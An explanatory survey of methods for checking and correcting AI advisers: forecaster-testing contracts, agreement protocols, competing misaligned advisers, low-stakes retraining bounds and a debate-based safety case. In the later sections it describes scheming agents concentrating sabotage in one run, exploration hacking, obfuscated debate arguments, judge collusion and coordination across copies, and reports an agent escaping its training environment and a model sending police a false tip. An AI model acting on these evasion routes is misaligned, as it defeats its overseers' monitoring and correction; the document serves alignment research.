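Alice could offer Bob a contract that only an informed forecaster would want to accept, instead of testing him. Barreras and Riascos propose paying each forecaster a small bonus plus the amount by which their score beats a rival's. Suppose the chance of rain could be 20 or 80 per cent, and Alice scores forecasts by squared error. An ignorant Bob does best to say 50 per cent, but his score is then worse than an informed rival's by 0.09 on average. With a bonus of 0.05, an informed Bob expects to gain at least 0.05, while an ignorant Bob expects to lose 0.04 against an informed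 rival. The formula in the paper's proof would set the bonus at 0.18, which is too large to deter him. The contract works even for a single forecast, but it assumes that an ignorant Bob judges the contract by its worst case. Two ignorant forecasters who agree to give identical forecasts would both collect the bonus.

*Testing Experts Who Can Learn* (Whitmeyer and Zhang, 2026) presents a test that doesn't require a rival forecaster. The paper defines an expert as someone who can find things out, and a charlatan as someone who can't. Its contract pays the forecaster a fee and asks him to name the outcome he thinks least likely. If that outcome occurs, he pays a penalty.

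In their example, one of two models is correct. Each gives a different outcome a probability of ¾, and an expert can run a pilot study that points to the correct model three times out of four. Someone who considers the models equally likely pays the penalty half the time without the study and three-eighths of the time with it. Suppose the study costs 1, the penalty is 16 and the fee is 7.5. Then:

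- the charlatan expects 7.5 − 8 = −0.5 and refuses;
- the expert expects 7.5 − 6 − 1 = 0.5 and accepts.

Experts with other beliefs also accept, either because the study is worthwhile or because they are confident enough without it. For this to work in general, Alice must know a minimum benefit and a maximum cost of learning that apply to every expert who would otherwise refuse. Bob must also be risk neutral, and Alice must be able to set a large enough penalty.

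Whitmeyer and Zhang also prove that if experts can't learn, any contract that every expert accepts is acceptable to every charlatan. Even when experts can learn, no contract can deter every charlatan, because whether they accept depends on their beliefs. In the example, a charlatan who is certain of one model expects to gain 3.5 and accepts, even if the model is wrong. The contract therefore deters charlatans who know they are ignorant, but not overconfident ones. It also works only if the forecaster cares about the payment, and a user may not know whether an AI system does.

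### Avoiding harm without identifying the expert

A user may not need to know whether Bob is informed if following him does no harm. Echenique and Shmaya (2007), in *You won't harm me if you fool me*, consider a decision-maker who already has a theory of how events unfold and meets a new one that matters for her choices. They construct a test with two properties:

- a true theory is guaranteed to pass;
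- a false theory passes only if adopting it in place of her initial theory would not cause her substantial harm.

The protection is relative to what she would have done anyway, so a bad new theory may pass if her initial theory is bad. She also needs to have an initial theory. The test treats the two theories differently because she is deciding whether to give up her own.

A simple rule has both properties. Alice follows Bob's theory until the observed events are more than 20 times as probable under her own theory as under his. If Bob's theory is true, the chance that this ever happens is at most 1 in 20. Until it happens, Bob's total loss exceeds what Alice's would have been under her own theory by at most ln 20, or about 3, where the loss on each forecast is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome. Over 1,000 forecasts, that averages at most 0.003 per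 forecast, so Alice loses little accuracy by following Bob even if he is entirely ignorant.

Echenique and Shmaya also study what happens when many cautious decision-makers with different initial theories apply such tests. In some versions the group rejects most theories, true or false, while in others it accepts true theories and rejects false ones.

The simple rule above has a more serious weakness for a user who faces rare, important decisions. Its limit of 3 applies only until Alice rejects Bob's theory, and does not include the forecast that makes her reject it. If Bob gives a disaster a probability of one in a million when her own theory gives it one in ten, a single occurrence is enough for her to reject his theory, but by then she has already acted on his forecast.

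## A person and a model exchanging predictions until they agree

So far the user has only received forecasts and tracked their accuracy. But a doctor who consults a diagnostic model has information that the model lacks, such as how the patient reacts to touch, and could respond to its forecast with their own. Economists have studied exchanges like this since the 1970s.

### Aumann's theorem and its assumptions

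In 1976 Robert Aumann proved that two people can't "agree to disagree" if they start with a common prior, use Bayes' rule to update on whatever each of them learns, and have common knowledge of their current estimates. A common prior means that they start with the same probabilities for every possible state of the world. Common knowledge means that each knows both estimates, knows that the other knows them, and so on. Under these conditions the two estimates must be equal, even if neither person knows what evidence the other has.

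*The Complexity of Agreement* (Aaronson, 2005) analyzes how such a pair could reach agreement by taking turns announcing their current estimates, with each revising after hearing the other. To come within ε of each other with probability 1 − δ, they need on the order of 1/(δε²) messages, however much each of them knows.

One of Aaronson's examples shows how much the theorem requires. Bob puts the chance of useful quantum computers by 2050 at 5 per cent, and Alice replies that she puts it at 90. If they are Bayesians with a common prior, Alice should expect Bob's next estimate to be 90 per cent on average, though few real conversations go this way.

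The theorem assumes a common prior, which a person and an AI system do not have. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, a 2025 analysis of agents who start with different priors, allows them extra steps to reach a common one, in proportion to the number of possible states. Ten thousand yes-or-no facts allow 2^10,000 states. Nobody could take that many steps or do exact Bayesian updating over that many states. Aaronson describes a way for agents with limited computing power to imitate exact updating, but its running time is exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶), which equals a billion when ε and δ are both 0.1. The theorem also assumes that both parties are honest.

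### Calibration in place of a common prior

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, obtain nearly the same bound without a prior. Each day brings a new case, about which the model and the person have different information:

1. The model announces a forecast.
2. The person replies with a forecast, which may take the model's into account.
3. They continue in turn until two successive forecasts are within ε of each other.
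4. Both learn the outcome.

Each party must satisfy a condition called conversation calibration. On all the days when the other party predicts *v′* and this party replies *v* at a given turn, the outcome must average *v*. In practice, the condition groups the other party's forecasts into ranges and allows some error. It ignores everything said before the other party's last message, which keeps the number of groups of days manageable. A Bayesian with a correct prior would satisfy it automatically, but a simple algorithm that knows only past forecasts and outcomes can also satisfy it.

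The condition makes every disagreement improve accuracy. Suppose that on *n* days the model said *v′* and the person replied *v*. Since the outcomes yₜ average *v* on those days,

Σ (v′ − yₜ)² − Σ (v − yₜ)² = n(v′ − v)².

On days when the two forecasts differ by at least ε, the reply lowers the total squared error by at least ε² per day. As long as more than a fraction δ of conversations continue, each turn therefore lowers the average squared error over all days by at least δε². That average is between 0 and 1, so there are at most 1/(δε²) such turns. After that, the parties have agreed on at least 1 − δ of the days.

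Suppose a model and a doctor each estimate the chance that a patient needs surgery, and count forecasts within 0.05 of each other as agreement. The model has the patient's blood test result, and the doctor can feel whether the abdomen is tender. For 100 patients, the model's first forecast is 0.5.

| Turn | Forecasts | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Model | 0.5 for all 100 | 25.0 |
| 2. Doctor | 0.8 for the 40 with tenderness, 0.3 for the other 60 | 19.0 |
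| 3. Model | 0.8 for the 40, 0.2 for 30 of the others, 0.4 for the last 30 | 18.4 |
| 4. Doctor | accepts 0.2 and 0.4 | 18.4 |

In this example, 32 of the 40 patients with tenderness need surgery. Of the 60 without tenderness, 6 of the 30 with one blood test result need surgery, as do 12 of the 30 with the other. Half of all patients with each blood test result need surgery, so the model opens with 0.5. The test becomes useful only when the model can infer from the doctor's 0.3 that the abdomen isn't tender. A doctor who operates when the chance is above 0.35 would operate on none of the 60 patients after turn 2, but on 30 of them after turn 4.

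The worst case is much slower. With ε and δ both 0.1, the bound is 1,000 turns, or 250 if the model's opening forecasts are at least as accurate as always saying 0.5. The calibration errors must also be small, which takes many conversations. With the constants in Collina and colleagues' proof, guaranteeing agreement within 2,000 turns would take about 14 trillion conversations. The guarantee also applies only to a long run of conversations. Collina and colleagues can extend it to a single conversation only by again assuming that the person and the model are Bayesians with a common prior.

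### When agreement wastes information

Two parties can agree on a poor forecast. Suppose Alice and Bob each see a separate fair coin toss, and an event happens if exactly one coin lands heads. Each says 50 per cent, so they agree at once, although they could work out the outcome by sharing what they saw. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, a 2024 work on forecasting under practical constraints, lists the question of when the agreed estimate is approximately correct as open.

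*Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compares the parties' final forecasts with those of a chosen class of joint rules, which forecast from both parties' information. Although the parties exchange only forecasts, their final forecasts will have almost as low an average squared error as the best rule in the class if two conditions hold.

The first condition, on effort, compares each party's predictions with a class of rules that use only that party's own information. On the days when the other party said *v′* and this party replied *v*, no rule in the class should have predicted better than *v*. This is a form of swap regret, and it is stricter than conversation calibration if the class includes constant forecasts.

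The second is the weak-learning condition, which requires that whenever some joint rule predicts better than a constant forecast of the average, some rule that uses only one party's information also beats that constant forecast, if only slightly. The coin example fails this condition because neither coin alone helps predict the event. If each head instead added 30 percentage points to the chance of the event, either coin would help on its own. Linear rules, which add up a weighted contribution from each piece of information, satisfy the condition.

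The conversation eventually reaches a turn where neither party's rules can improve the forecasts much. On the days when the forecast at that turn was 0.3, no joint rule can predict noticeably better than 0.3. If one could, then by weak learning one party's own rules could too, and that party would already have used them. The same holds for every other forecast value.

Collina and colleagues also prove that the parties need to talk. In one of their examples, the best rule is linear for each party alone and for both together, but no formula that combines the two solo forecasts is as accurate as the joint rule.

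### A model that wants a particular decision

All of this assumes that both parties act in good faith. The strategic forecaster described earlier announces 0.5 on 30 safe days and 30 unsafe ones to make the user act more often. A user with no information of their own repeats these forecasts, so every conversation ends at turn 2. Both parties are conversation-calibrated, but the user gains nothing.

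Users are better protected if they have their own information, such as the visible sign that marked some of the unsafe days. Suppose 10 of the 60 days with a forecast of 0.5 have the sign. The user replies with 0 on those days and 0.6 on the other 50, and the forecaster repeats 0.6. The user gains 5 units, as they did with separate calibration on marked and unmarked days, but without having to tell anyone what the sign is.

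The user can check the model's conversation calibration from the transcript, because it depends only on forecasts and outcomes, but the check takes a lot of data. If each party's forecasts are sorted into ten ranges, there are 100 pairs of ranges at every turn. Estimating the average outcome for one pair with a standard error of 0.05 takes about 100 conversations, so checking a single turn could take 10,000.

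The stricter condition in *Collaborative Prediction* would rule out the strategic forecaster. On the 60 days when it predicted 0.5, a rule using the forecaster's information could have predicted 1 on the safe days and 0 on the unsafe ones. But the user can't discover this without access to that information.

In another version of the 2024 protocol, the parties exchange recommended actions instead of probabilities. This version needs only about 1/(εδ) turns, or 100 in the earlier example. However, its calibration condition applies to the forecasts behind the model's recommendations, and the user never sees those forecasts. The user can only check whether some other action would have worked better on the days when the model made a given recommendation.

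A user could also enforce calibration by controlling what the model contributes. Collina and colleagues describe a program that turns any model into a conversation-calibrated partner, whatever the other party does. The model supplies the opening forecast, and a separate routine produces every later one from the outcomes that followed similar replies in the past. The guarantee holds even for a dishonest model, provided the user is calibrated too. But the model can't add any information after its opening forecast. In the surgery example, the program would answer the doctor's 0.3 with roughly 0.3, and the blood test would never help.

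If only the user is conversation-calibrated, each of their replies is still at least about as accurate as the forecast it answers. But the model can undo this progress on its next turn, so there is no longer a limit on how many turns they may need to agree. The user's later replies may also be worse than their first, since a person can stay calibrated while ignoring something they knew earlier. A user who meets the stricter condition avoids this, because their average squared error at every turn is nearly as low as that of the best rule in their own class, whatever the model says. A dishonest model can still withhold information.

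This guarantee holds on average, so it has the same weakness as the earlier regret bounds. With δ = 0.1, one conversation in ten may continue without agreement, and those may be the ones about the most important decisions.

### Learning when to rely on a stated confidence

Most people who use an AI system see one prediction with a confidence value and then decide. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2026) studies how quickly a person can learn from experience when to rely on such predictions. Before each yes-or-no decision, the person notes their own confidence that an event will happen and sees the model's. Afterward they learn the outcome, whichever option they chose.

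Without further assumptions, the person has to learn separately what to do for every pair of confidence values. If the person's confidence can take |H| values and the model's can take |B|, then in some situations any learner will have an expected regret of at least order √(|H| · |B| · T) over *T* decisions.

Learning is faster if the two confidence values are "aligned", meaning that the event never becomes less likely when either party's confidence rises and the other's doesn't fall. The best policy then sets a threshold on the model's confidence for each level of the person's own confidence. A doctor who is fairly sure that a treatment will help might go ahead when the model's confidence is above 0.4, and a doubtful one only when it is above 0.8. Corvelo Benz and colleagues give an algorithm that learns these thresholds with regret of order √(|H| · T log T), which doesn't depend on the number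 of values the model can report. When |H| is small, they improve this to √(T log T).

With five levels for the person, 100 for the model and 10,000 decisions, the three formulas give about 2,236, 679 and 303 if the constant factors are 1.

The algorithms were also run on data from two human-subject studies in which participants solved simple tasks with the help of AI models. A learner that assumed perfect alignment could have lower regret than one that didn't, even when the confidence values satisfied only a weaker form of alignment.

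These results assume that the cases come from a fixed distribution, so they aren't worst-case guarantees. A deceptive model could also exploit the threshold rule by reporting its highest confidence when it predicts that acting will fail. Someone using a threshold can't learn to act at a confidence of 0.7 but refuse at 0.95, though the slower learner could, because it treats every pair of values separately.

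### Competition among misaligned advisers

A user can protect their own accuracy in these ways but can't make a model reveal what it knows, though competition from other models might. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) consider a user who can consult several advisers, each with its own aims. Each adviser first commits to a rule for how it will converse, as a developer does by releasing a model with fixed weights. The user knows these rules and makes the best use of them.

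No single adviser has to share the user's aims, but some weighted average of the advisers' aims must come close to them. If u(a, y) is the user's payoff from action *a* in state *y*, and Uᵢ(a, y) is adviser *i*'s, there must be non-negative weights wᵢ that add up to 1 and a constant *c* such that

|Σᵢ wᵢ Uᵢ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

for every action and state. Collina and colleagues give the example of a doctor who consults models sponsored by drug companies. Each model values the patient's health but also prefers its sponsor's drug. Suppose there are two companies, and each model adds 0.2 to its payoff when the doctor prescribes its sponsor's drug and subtracts 0.2 when the doctor prescribes the rival's. These biases cancel, so the average of the two payoffs is exactly the patient's benefit.

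In one version of the game, the user evaluates all the advisers and then works only with the best. In a Nash equilibrium, no adviser can gain by changing its rule alone. The theorem guarantees that in every such equilibrium, the user does at most 2ε worse than with a perfectly aligned adviser. Suppose the patients' average benefit were 0.6 in an equilibrium but would be 0.8 with a perfectly aligned adviser. Switching to that adviser's rule would raise the average of the two models' payoffs by 0.2, so at least one model would gain from it. That model could switch and the doctor would choose it, so the original situation wasn't an equilibrium.

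The same bound holds for a user who talks to all the advisers, if a perfectly aligned adviser could always lead the user to the best action. Another version covers users who choose somewhat randomly, but it relies on conversations that end in agreement. For two actions, an estimation error of 0.1 and a 5 per cent chance of failure, its formula requires about 10¹⁴ turns.

The condition on the advisers' aims might hold by chance. If all developers try to match the user's aims and their errors are independent, the errors average out as the number of models grows. But for ten actions, ten states and ε = 0.1, the paper's formula requires 415 models for 95 per cent confidence, and the user could still lose 0.2. Developers who use similar data and methods probably make similar errors, which would not average out.

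To test the condition, the researchers had a language model rate 1,000 moral scenarios and treated its ratings as the user's preferences. They then reworded the prompt 100 times to produce 100 imperfect advisers. The best weighted combination had a mean squared error about 52 per cent lower than the best single adviser's. When the target was people's average ratings of films, the reduction was 71 to 75 per cent. A simple average of the advisers did poorly in both cases. Combinations of nine language models also matched individual Americans' answers to opinion surveys better than the best single model did. These results are encouraging, but they measure average error, and the theorem requires a limit on the largest error. Rewording a prompt also only adds noise, which is a milder form of misalignment than an adviser having its own goals.

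In simulations of the selection game with up to six advisers and three to nine actions, the user's payoff never fell below the theoretical bound, although it sometimes equalled it. Adding a second adviser usually brought a significant improvement.

Unlike a regret bound, the theorem doesn't protect against every sequence of events. It assumes that everyone knows the true probabilities and that the advisers reach an equilibrium. Collina and colleagues acknowledge that equilibria are computationally hard to find even in simpler games. Advisers could also coordinate to avoid competing, since an equilibrium only rules out gains from one adviser changing its rule alone.

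Competition also can't remove a bias that all the advisers share. Suppose every AI system in the market gets an extra payoff of 0.4 whenever the user gives AI systems more control. Every weighted average of their payoffs then includes the same 0.4. The constant *c* can offset half of it, which leaves ε at 0.2, so the user could still lose 0.4 under the guarantee, however many systems compete.

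## Retraining a model while each decision has low stakes

The methods so far help users choose among models or interpret a model's output, but they leave the model unchanged. A developer can also retrain the model on its past decisions, so that bad behavior does harm only until the next update. In 2021 Paul Christiano worked out when this would be enough, under the name "low-stakes alignment".

### Stakes, latency and the bound

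Christiano calls a situation low stakes if no small number of decisions matters much. People then care only about the system's average behavior over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. This requires that AI systems can't quickly corrupt their own training or seize resources from people. If they try, the developer has time to change their behavior before anything irreversible happens.

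In the formal version, a model makes *T* decisions. Uₜ(y) is the expected total utility if the model gives output *y* in round *t* and a perfectly aligned model makes every later decision. Two quantities describe the situation:

- The stakes, ρ, are the largest difference that the choice of output in a single round can make to Uₜ.
- The latency, *k*, is the delay before feedback takes effect. The model that makes decision *t* + *k* has trained on all the data up to decision *t*.

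The goal is a total utility within order ρk√T of what an aligned model would achieve, where ρk is roughly the most damage the model can do before retraining changes it.

Because Uₜ includes later consequences, it covers harms that ordinary regret leaves out. In the earlier example of advisers A and B, the user's choice on the first day determined the loss on every later day, yet regret was zero. Here that first choice would make ρ nearly as large as everything at stake, so the bound would correctly give no protection.

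The argument for the bound starts by splitting the total loss into one piece per round. Let yₜ be the model's actual output in round *t* and aₜ the output an aligned model would give. Uₜ(yₜ) and Uₜ₊₁(aₜ₊₁) describe the same course of events, in which the model makes the first *t* decisions and an aligned model makes the rest, so they are equal. When we add up the losses from each round, all the intermediate terms cancel:

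Σₜ [Uₜ(aₜ) − Uₜ(yₜ)] = U₁(a₁) − U_T(y_T).

The right side is the utility of an aligned model minus the utility actually achieved. Suppose there are three decisions, and an aligned model making all of them would achieve a utility of 1. If the actual model makes the first decision and the aligned model makes the other two, the utility is 0.98. If the actual model makes the first two, the utility is still 0.98, and if it makes all three, 0.95. The losses from the three decisions are 0.02, 0 and 0.03, which add up to the total loss of 0.05.

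The question about long-run consequences thus becomes an ordinary online learning problem in which the loss in each round is at most ρ. If a learning method has regret of order √T when losses lie between 0 and 1, its regret here is of order ρ√T, and Christiano allows an extra factor of *k* for the delay.

Suppose the total value at stake is 1, the model makes 10,000 decisions and the latency is 10. With the constant factor set to 1, the bound is 1,000ρ:

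| Stakes ρ | Bound on total loss | Loss if every decision is as bad as possible |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| 0.0001 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 1 | everything |
| 0.01 | 10 | everything |

If ρ = 0.00001, the model can lose at most about 1 per cent of the total value at stake. If ρ = 0.01, the bound is ten times that total, so it provides no useful guarantee.

The last column shows how much of the protection comes from retraining. In the first row, even a model that always made the worst possible choice could lose only 0.1, and retraining reduces this to 0.01. Christiano's formula improves on the last column only if the latency is less than √T, which is 100 decisions here. A developer may be able to do better by running *k* copies of the model in rotation, so that each copy has learned from its last decision before it makes another. Each copy's regret is then of order ρ√(T/k), so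 the total is of order ρ√(kT), or about 0.003 in the first row.

### Steps without a proof

Gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, satisfies the √T regret bound only when the loss is convex in the model's parameters. It adjusts the parameters a little after each decision, in the direction that would have reduced the loss. With a convex loss, the slope at the current parameters limits how much better any other setting could be. Every round with a substantial loss therefore moves the model toward the better setting, so there can't be many such rounds. If *D* is the largest distance between two settings and *G* is the steepest slope, regret is at most *DG*√*T*.

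A neural network's loss isn't convex, so training may stop at a setting where the slope is zero even though another setting is much better. Christiano answers that imperfect training hurts aligned and unaligned models alike, so the sensible comparison is with the best model that training can find. He calls the argument for such a bound heuristic. The experiments he knew of were broadly consistent with it, and he was prepared to change his mind if later ones weren't.

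The bound therefore depends on whether training can find an aligned model at all. If an aligned model is much harder to learn than an equally capable one with other aims, the best learnable model could be unaligned, and the bound would only guarantee doing as well as that model. Christiano thinks any satisfactory alignment method must come with an explanation of why the aligned model is not much harder to find. Standard regret also uses a fixed target, but the model improves during deployment, so the target must improve with it. He suggests comparing the model with the most capable aligned model at the end of training, or with modified versions of itself, as in his proposal for predictors that fail selectively.

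The largest gap in the argument is its assumption that the developer can compute the objective Uₜ(y), or at least estimate it without bias. The best decision may depend on facts that nobody will learn for years. Christiano therefore settles for the weaker goal of doing as well as the aligned model in subjective expectation, instead of on every possible sequence of events. This gives up the worst-case guarantee, because someone now has to judge which decisions look good, and that judgment may be wrong.

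Christiano chose the low-stakes setting because it leaves one main problem, which is how to score decisions that people can't evaluate unaided. When the cases a model receives begin to change, the model may behave badly for a while, but retraining corrects it before it does much harm. The developer therefore doesn't have to anticipate every unusual case.

### A safety case based on debate

Debate is one proposed way to score such decisions. Two AI systems argue about an answer, a judge picks the winner, and training rewards the winner. Proponents hope that a capable opponent will point out flaws the judge would have missed. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), which comes mainly from the UK government's AI Security Institute, combines debate with Christiano's bound. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is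 safe in a particular setting. This one is a sketch because much of the evidence doesn't exist yet.

The setting is an AI company that uses an agent to do AI research, and the main risk is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by faking data. The agent works in an offline data centre. Developers send it a question, let it run for perhaps 12 hours on work that would take a human one to two weeks, receive something like a research paper, and reset the data centre. A second copy of the model answers developers' questions but can't run code.

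The argument has four claims:

1. Training has brought the debaters close to a global equilibrium, where neither could do much better with a different policy.
2. In any such equilibrium, the agent errs in at most a small fraction ε′ of cases.
3. During deployment, the error rate stays below a slightly higher limit, ε.
4. At that error rate, the agent can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

The main threat to claim 1 is exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training never reinforces them. For example, a debater might never use a good counterargument, to keep people from learning about it. Developers would need evidence that the model isn't passing up large rewards this way. Buhl and colleagues have several ideas for getting this evidence but say that nobody yet knows how to do so reliably.

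People can't check the answers this method is meant for, so the sketch supports Claim 2 by comparing debate with a process that is impractical to run, in which judges consider every possible argument and counterargument. If that process would usually reach the truth, and debate reaches the same verdicts, then debate also usually reaches the truth. Both conditions could fail. The judge is an AI imitation of human judgment, so it inherits people's systematic errors and might even collude with the debaters. A dishonest debater might also use an obfuscated argument, whose flaw is too hard for either side to find. The institute designed a new protocol to make such arguments a losing strategy. One system breaks a claim into smaller claims and the other assigns them probabilities. But the protocol gives useful answers only when small changes in those probabilities don't change the verdict.

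Experiments offer only partial support. In the studies that Buhl and colleagues cite, debate helped judges when the debaters had information the judges lacked, but not when the debaters had little or no such advantage.

Claim 3 relies on continued training. A debate evaluates every answer and every action the agent takes, and the developer retrains the model every *k* steps with the same rewards as before. If new kinds of questions make the model less accurate, it begins to lose debates and training corrects it. Because training continues indefinitely, a model also can't safely wait until it is over to misbehave. The finished paper has to pass a stricter test, in which a specially trained checker debates it several times, and the developer uses the paper only if it passes every time.

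With both kinds of error included, the bound on total loss becomes

O(ρk√T + ρε′T).

The first term is the loss from adapting to new cases. The second covers the errors that debate allows even at equilibrium, which more training on the same rewards doesn't remove. In the earlier example, with ρ = 0.00001 and ε′ = 1 per cent, the terms are 0.01 and 0.001. But the second grows in proportion to the number of decisions, so the two are equal after a million decisions, and beyond that the second is larger.

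For claim 4, Buhl and colleagues assume that every remaining error is as harmful as a skilled adversary could make it. They argue that serious sabotage would take at least *Z* bad actions in a single run. Suppose a run has 2,000 actions, the error rate is 1 per cent and *Z* is 50. The agent makes an average of 20 errors per run, and if errors are independent, the chance of 50 or more is below one in a million.

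A scheming agent's errors would not be independent. It could behave perfectly in 99 runs and take only bad actions in the hundredth, and its average error rate would still be 1 per cent. Retraining within the run should stop this if debate catches the first few bad actions, but it does nothing about actions that debate misses. The error rate therefore has to hold within each run. According to the sketch, *Z* may also fall as the model becomes more capable, and copies of the model might coordinate across runs without communicating, because they come from the same underlying system.

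When stakes are high, claim 4 fails by definition, since a few errors are enough for disaster. Claim 3 fails as well, because retraining can correct a mistake only after the model has made it. The developer would need to know in advance that the model's good behavior in training would continue afterward. Buhl and colleagues suggest having debates about candidate actions before the agent takes any of them, but they expect this to solve only part of the problem. They think the low-stakes condition probably won't hold for the most dangerous superhuman systems. They hope that earlier systems, working under careful restrictions, could help with the research needed to make later ones safe. They conclude that even for low stakes, the argument isn't strong with the techniques available in 2025.

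### Debates with too many possible arguments

Claim 1 requires training to find an equilibrium, and minimizing regret is one way to do this. In a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, the players' average behavior approaches an equilibrium if both have low regret. The obstacle is the number of strategies. *AI Safety by Debate via Regret Minimization* (Hazan, 2023) estimates that a debate might have 2^1000 of them, since any sequence of sentences is a legal move.

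With 2^1000 strategies, Hedge's regret bound over a million rounds is still about 18,600 units, or 0.019 per round, because it grows only with the logarithm of the number of strategies. But Hedge keeps a separate weight for every strategy, and no computer could store that many.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate*, ask what a learner could do with help from an AI model that finds good replies. They represent the model as an oracle, a procedure that takes the opponent's past moves and returns the strategy that would have done best against them. But without further structure in the game, no fast algorithm that uses such an oracle can guarantee regret below about √N for *N* strategies, and here that is 2^500.

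A "smooth" oracle solves the problem by adding a random amount to each strategy's past score before choosing the highest. The learner calls the oracle once per round and plays the strategy it chooses, and its regret is at most of order √(T ln N). As with Hedge, the randomness keeps an opponent from predicting what the learner will do.

Chen and colleagues also give an algorithm that controls internal regret, the most a learner could have gained by replacing one action with another every time it used the first. Low internal regret means little on its own in a huge game, because a debater who picked sentences at random would use each one so rarely that replacing it would hardly matter. The algorithm therefore keeps both ordinary and internal regret to order √(T ln N). Its running time depends on the number of rounds, not the number of strategies.

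Swap regret, which allows a separate replacement for every action, is harder to control. *The Hidden Game Problem* (Buzaglo, Golowich and Hazan, 2025) assumes that a small hidden set of *r* strategies always beats all the others, as relevant and grammatical arguments might beat nonsense. Its algorithm starts with a single strategy, then repeatedly finds the replacement that would have done best for each strategy in its collection and adds it. These replacements all belong to the hidden set, so the collection stays small. The swap regret is of order √(T r³ log r), regardless of the total number of strategies, and ordinary regret stays low even if no hidden set exists.

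With the constant set to 1 and ten good strategies, the bound averages about 0.05 per round over a million rounds. With 100 good strategies, the total bound over those rounds exceeds a million, which makes it useless. Lowering the average to 0.1 would take about 460 million rounds. The published procedure stops adding strategies after roughly the first 20 of a million rounds. An opponent could wait until then before making some other good strategy better, so the proof works only if the search continues throughout the game.

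These results support only part of claim 1. They treat each call to the oracle as a single step, although finding the best of 2^1000 arguments may be extremely hard. A model that engages in exploration hacking deliberately leaves out some of the best replies, so it isn't such an oracle. Regret measures how well a debater does with the judge, so if the judge prefers a persuasive falsehood, a debater with low regret will learn to use it.

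Chen and colleagues tested whether randomness helps by having GPT-3.5 models debate 100 reading-comprehension questions. Adding noise to both the debaters' choice of words and the judge's scores made correct verdicts more common, but the evidence for this was weak (p = 0.045 on a one-tailed test). Hazan said the full algorithm was not yet practical.

### How quickly developers notice mistakes

Whether a real deployment has low stakes depends partly on how long bad decisions go undetected. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic had told it to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police did not know about the tip until Anthropic told them on October 7, 81 days later. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic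 Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". The model's instructions prohibited logging in, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms.

Other delays are much shorter. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports that an agent reached the internet from a training environment. According to TechSpot, in August 2026 OpenAI aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity, and to pause the activity if nobody could rule out a breach within another 30 minutes. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a newer system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

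Latency in Christiano's bound is a number of decisions, so the same delay matters more for a faster system. The table assumes one decision per second and gives the largest stakes that would keep the loss during the delay to 1 per cent of the total value:

| Delay | Decisions made | Largest stakes per decision |
|---|---|---|
| 35 seconds, to halt output | 35 | 1 part in 3,500 |
| 1 hour, for an alert and a pause | 3,600 | 1 part in 360,000 |
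| 2.5 hours, to stop the agent | 9,000 | 1 part in 900,000 |
| 81 days, until the police knew | 7 million | 1 part in 700 million |

A thousand copies working in parallel would make a thousand times as many decisions in the same period.

The 35-second figure is the least informative about total latency, because it is measured from when someone decides to intervene. In the Philadelphia case, a fast halt would have made no difference until somebody noticed the tip. OpenAI's system also covers only research workloads, and stopping a model limits further damage but doesn't correct the model. Total latency includes the time needed to notice a mistake, understand it, retrain the model and replace every running copy. If people check only a random sample of decisions, it also includes the wait until a bad decision appears in the sample.

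The false tip did little harm, since the website marked it as spam and never forwarded it to the police. Fortune reports that Anthropic was changing its training to make such behavior less likely, which is the kind of correction Christiano has in mind. Bot Mutiny adds that the company turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior. Cutting off access lowers ρ and better monitoring lowers *k*, the two quantities in the bound. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, likewise combines sandboxed environments during research with close monitoring when the company uses models internally.

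Agents with access to the open internet therefore don't clearly meet the low-stakes condition. Most of their decisions are minor, but ρ depends on the worst one available, and a single action could lead into a trap that no later training can undo. An agent in the debate safety case's offline data centre comes closer to meeting the condition, mainly because isolation limits what it can affect, so the claim that stakes are low depends on that isolation holding.

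### Small losses that add up

A situation can be unsafe even when each decision has low stakes. Christiano imagines a world full of safeguards, where any big change has to happen in tiny pieces spread over thousands of days. If people couldn't understand what the pieces were for, AI systems could still cause enormous harm, though gradually rather than through a sudden takeover.

Suppose a company hands its operations over to AI systems through 10,000 small changes, each of which can cost at most 0.0001 of the total value. With a latency of 10, Christiano's bound limits the loss to about 0.1 if someone can score every change correctly. If the judge can't recognise what is wrong with 30 per cent of the changes, the extra term in the debate bound, ρε′T, adds a possible loss of 0.3. If it can't recognise what is wrong with any of them, the company could lose everything without making a high-stakes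 decision.

Buhl and colleagues see a similar danger in research papers whose errors are harmful only in combination. Debating each action separately may miss the pattern, and they think catching it may take other methods. Faster retraining wouldn't help, because the model would only learn sooner to repeat the steps the judge had approved.

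## Asking a human whenever predictors disagree

Retraining corrects only the mistakes that someone notices, and people can usually check only a small sample of a fast system's decisions. In *Handling adversarial errors*, Christiano calculates that if people check 1 per cent of decisions at random, a model that has learned something false makes, on average, 99 bad decisions before a check catches one. A theorem that limits the model to ten mistakes counts only those that produced feedback, so it permits about 1,000 bad decisions.

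Such a theorem also doesn't limit when the mistakes happen. Christiano wants systems that stay safe even if mistakes are adversarial, meaning they come at the worst possible times. He gives two admittedly outlandish reasons why they might. Training could favor a schemer that performs well only while its survival depends on performing well. Or a predictor that uses Bayes' rule might give significant weight to the hypothesis that it is in a simulation whose operators will change the rules at a critical moment. Until then, this hypothesis makes the same predictions as the ordinary one, so no evidence counts against it.

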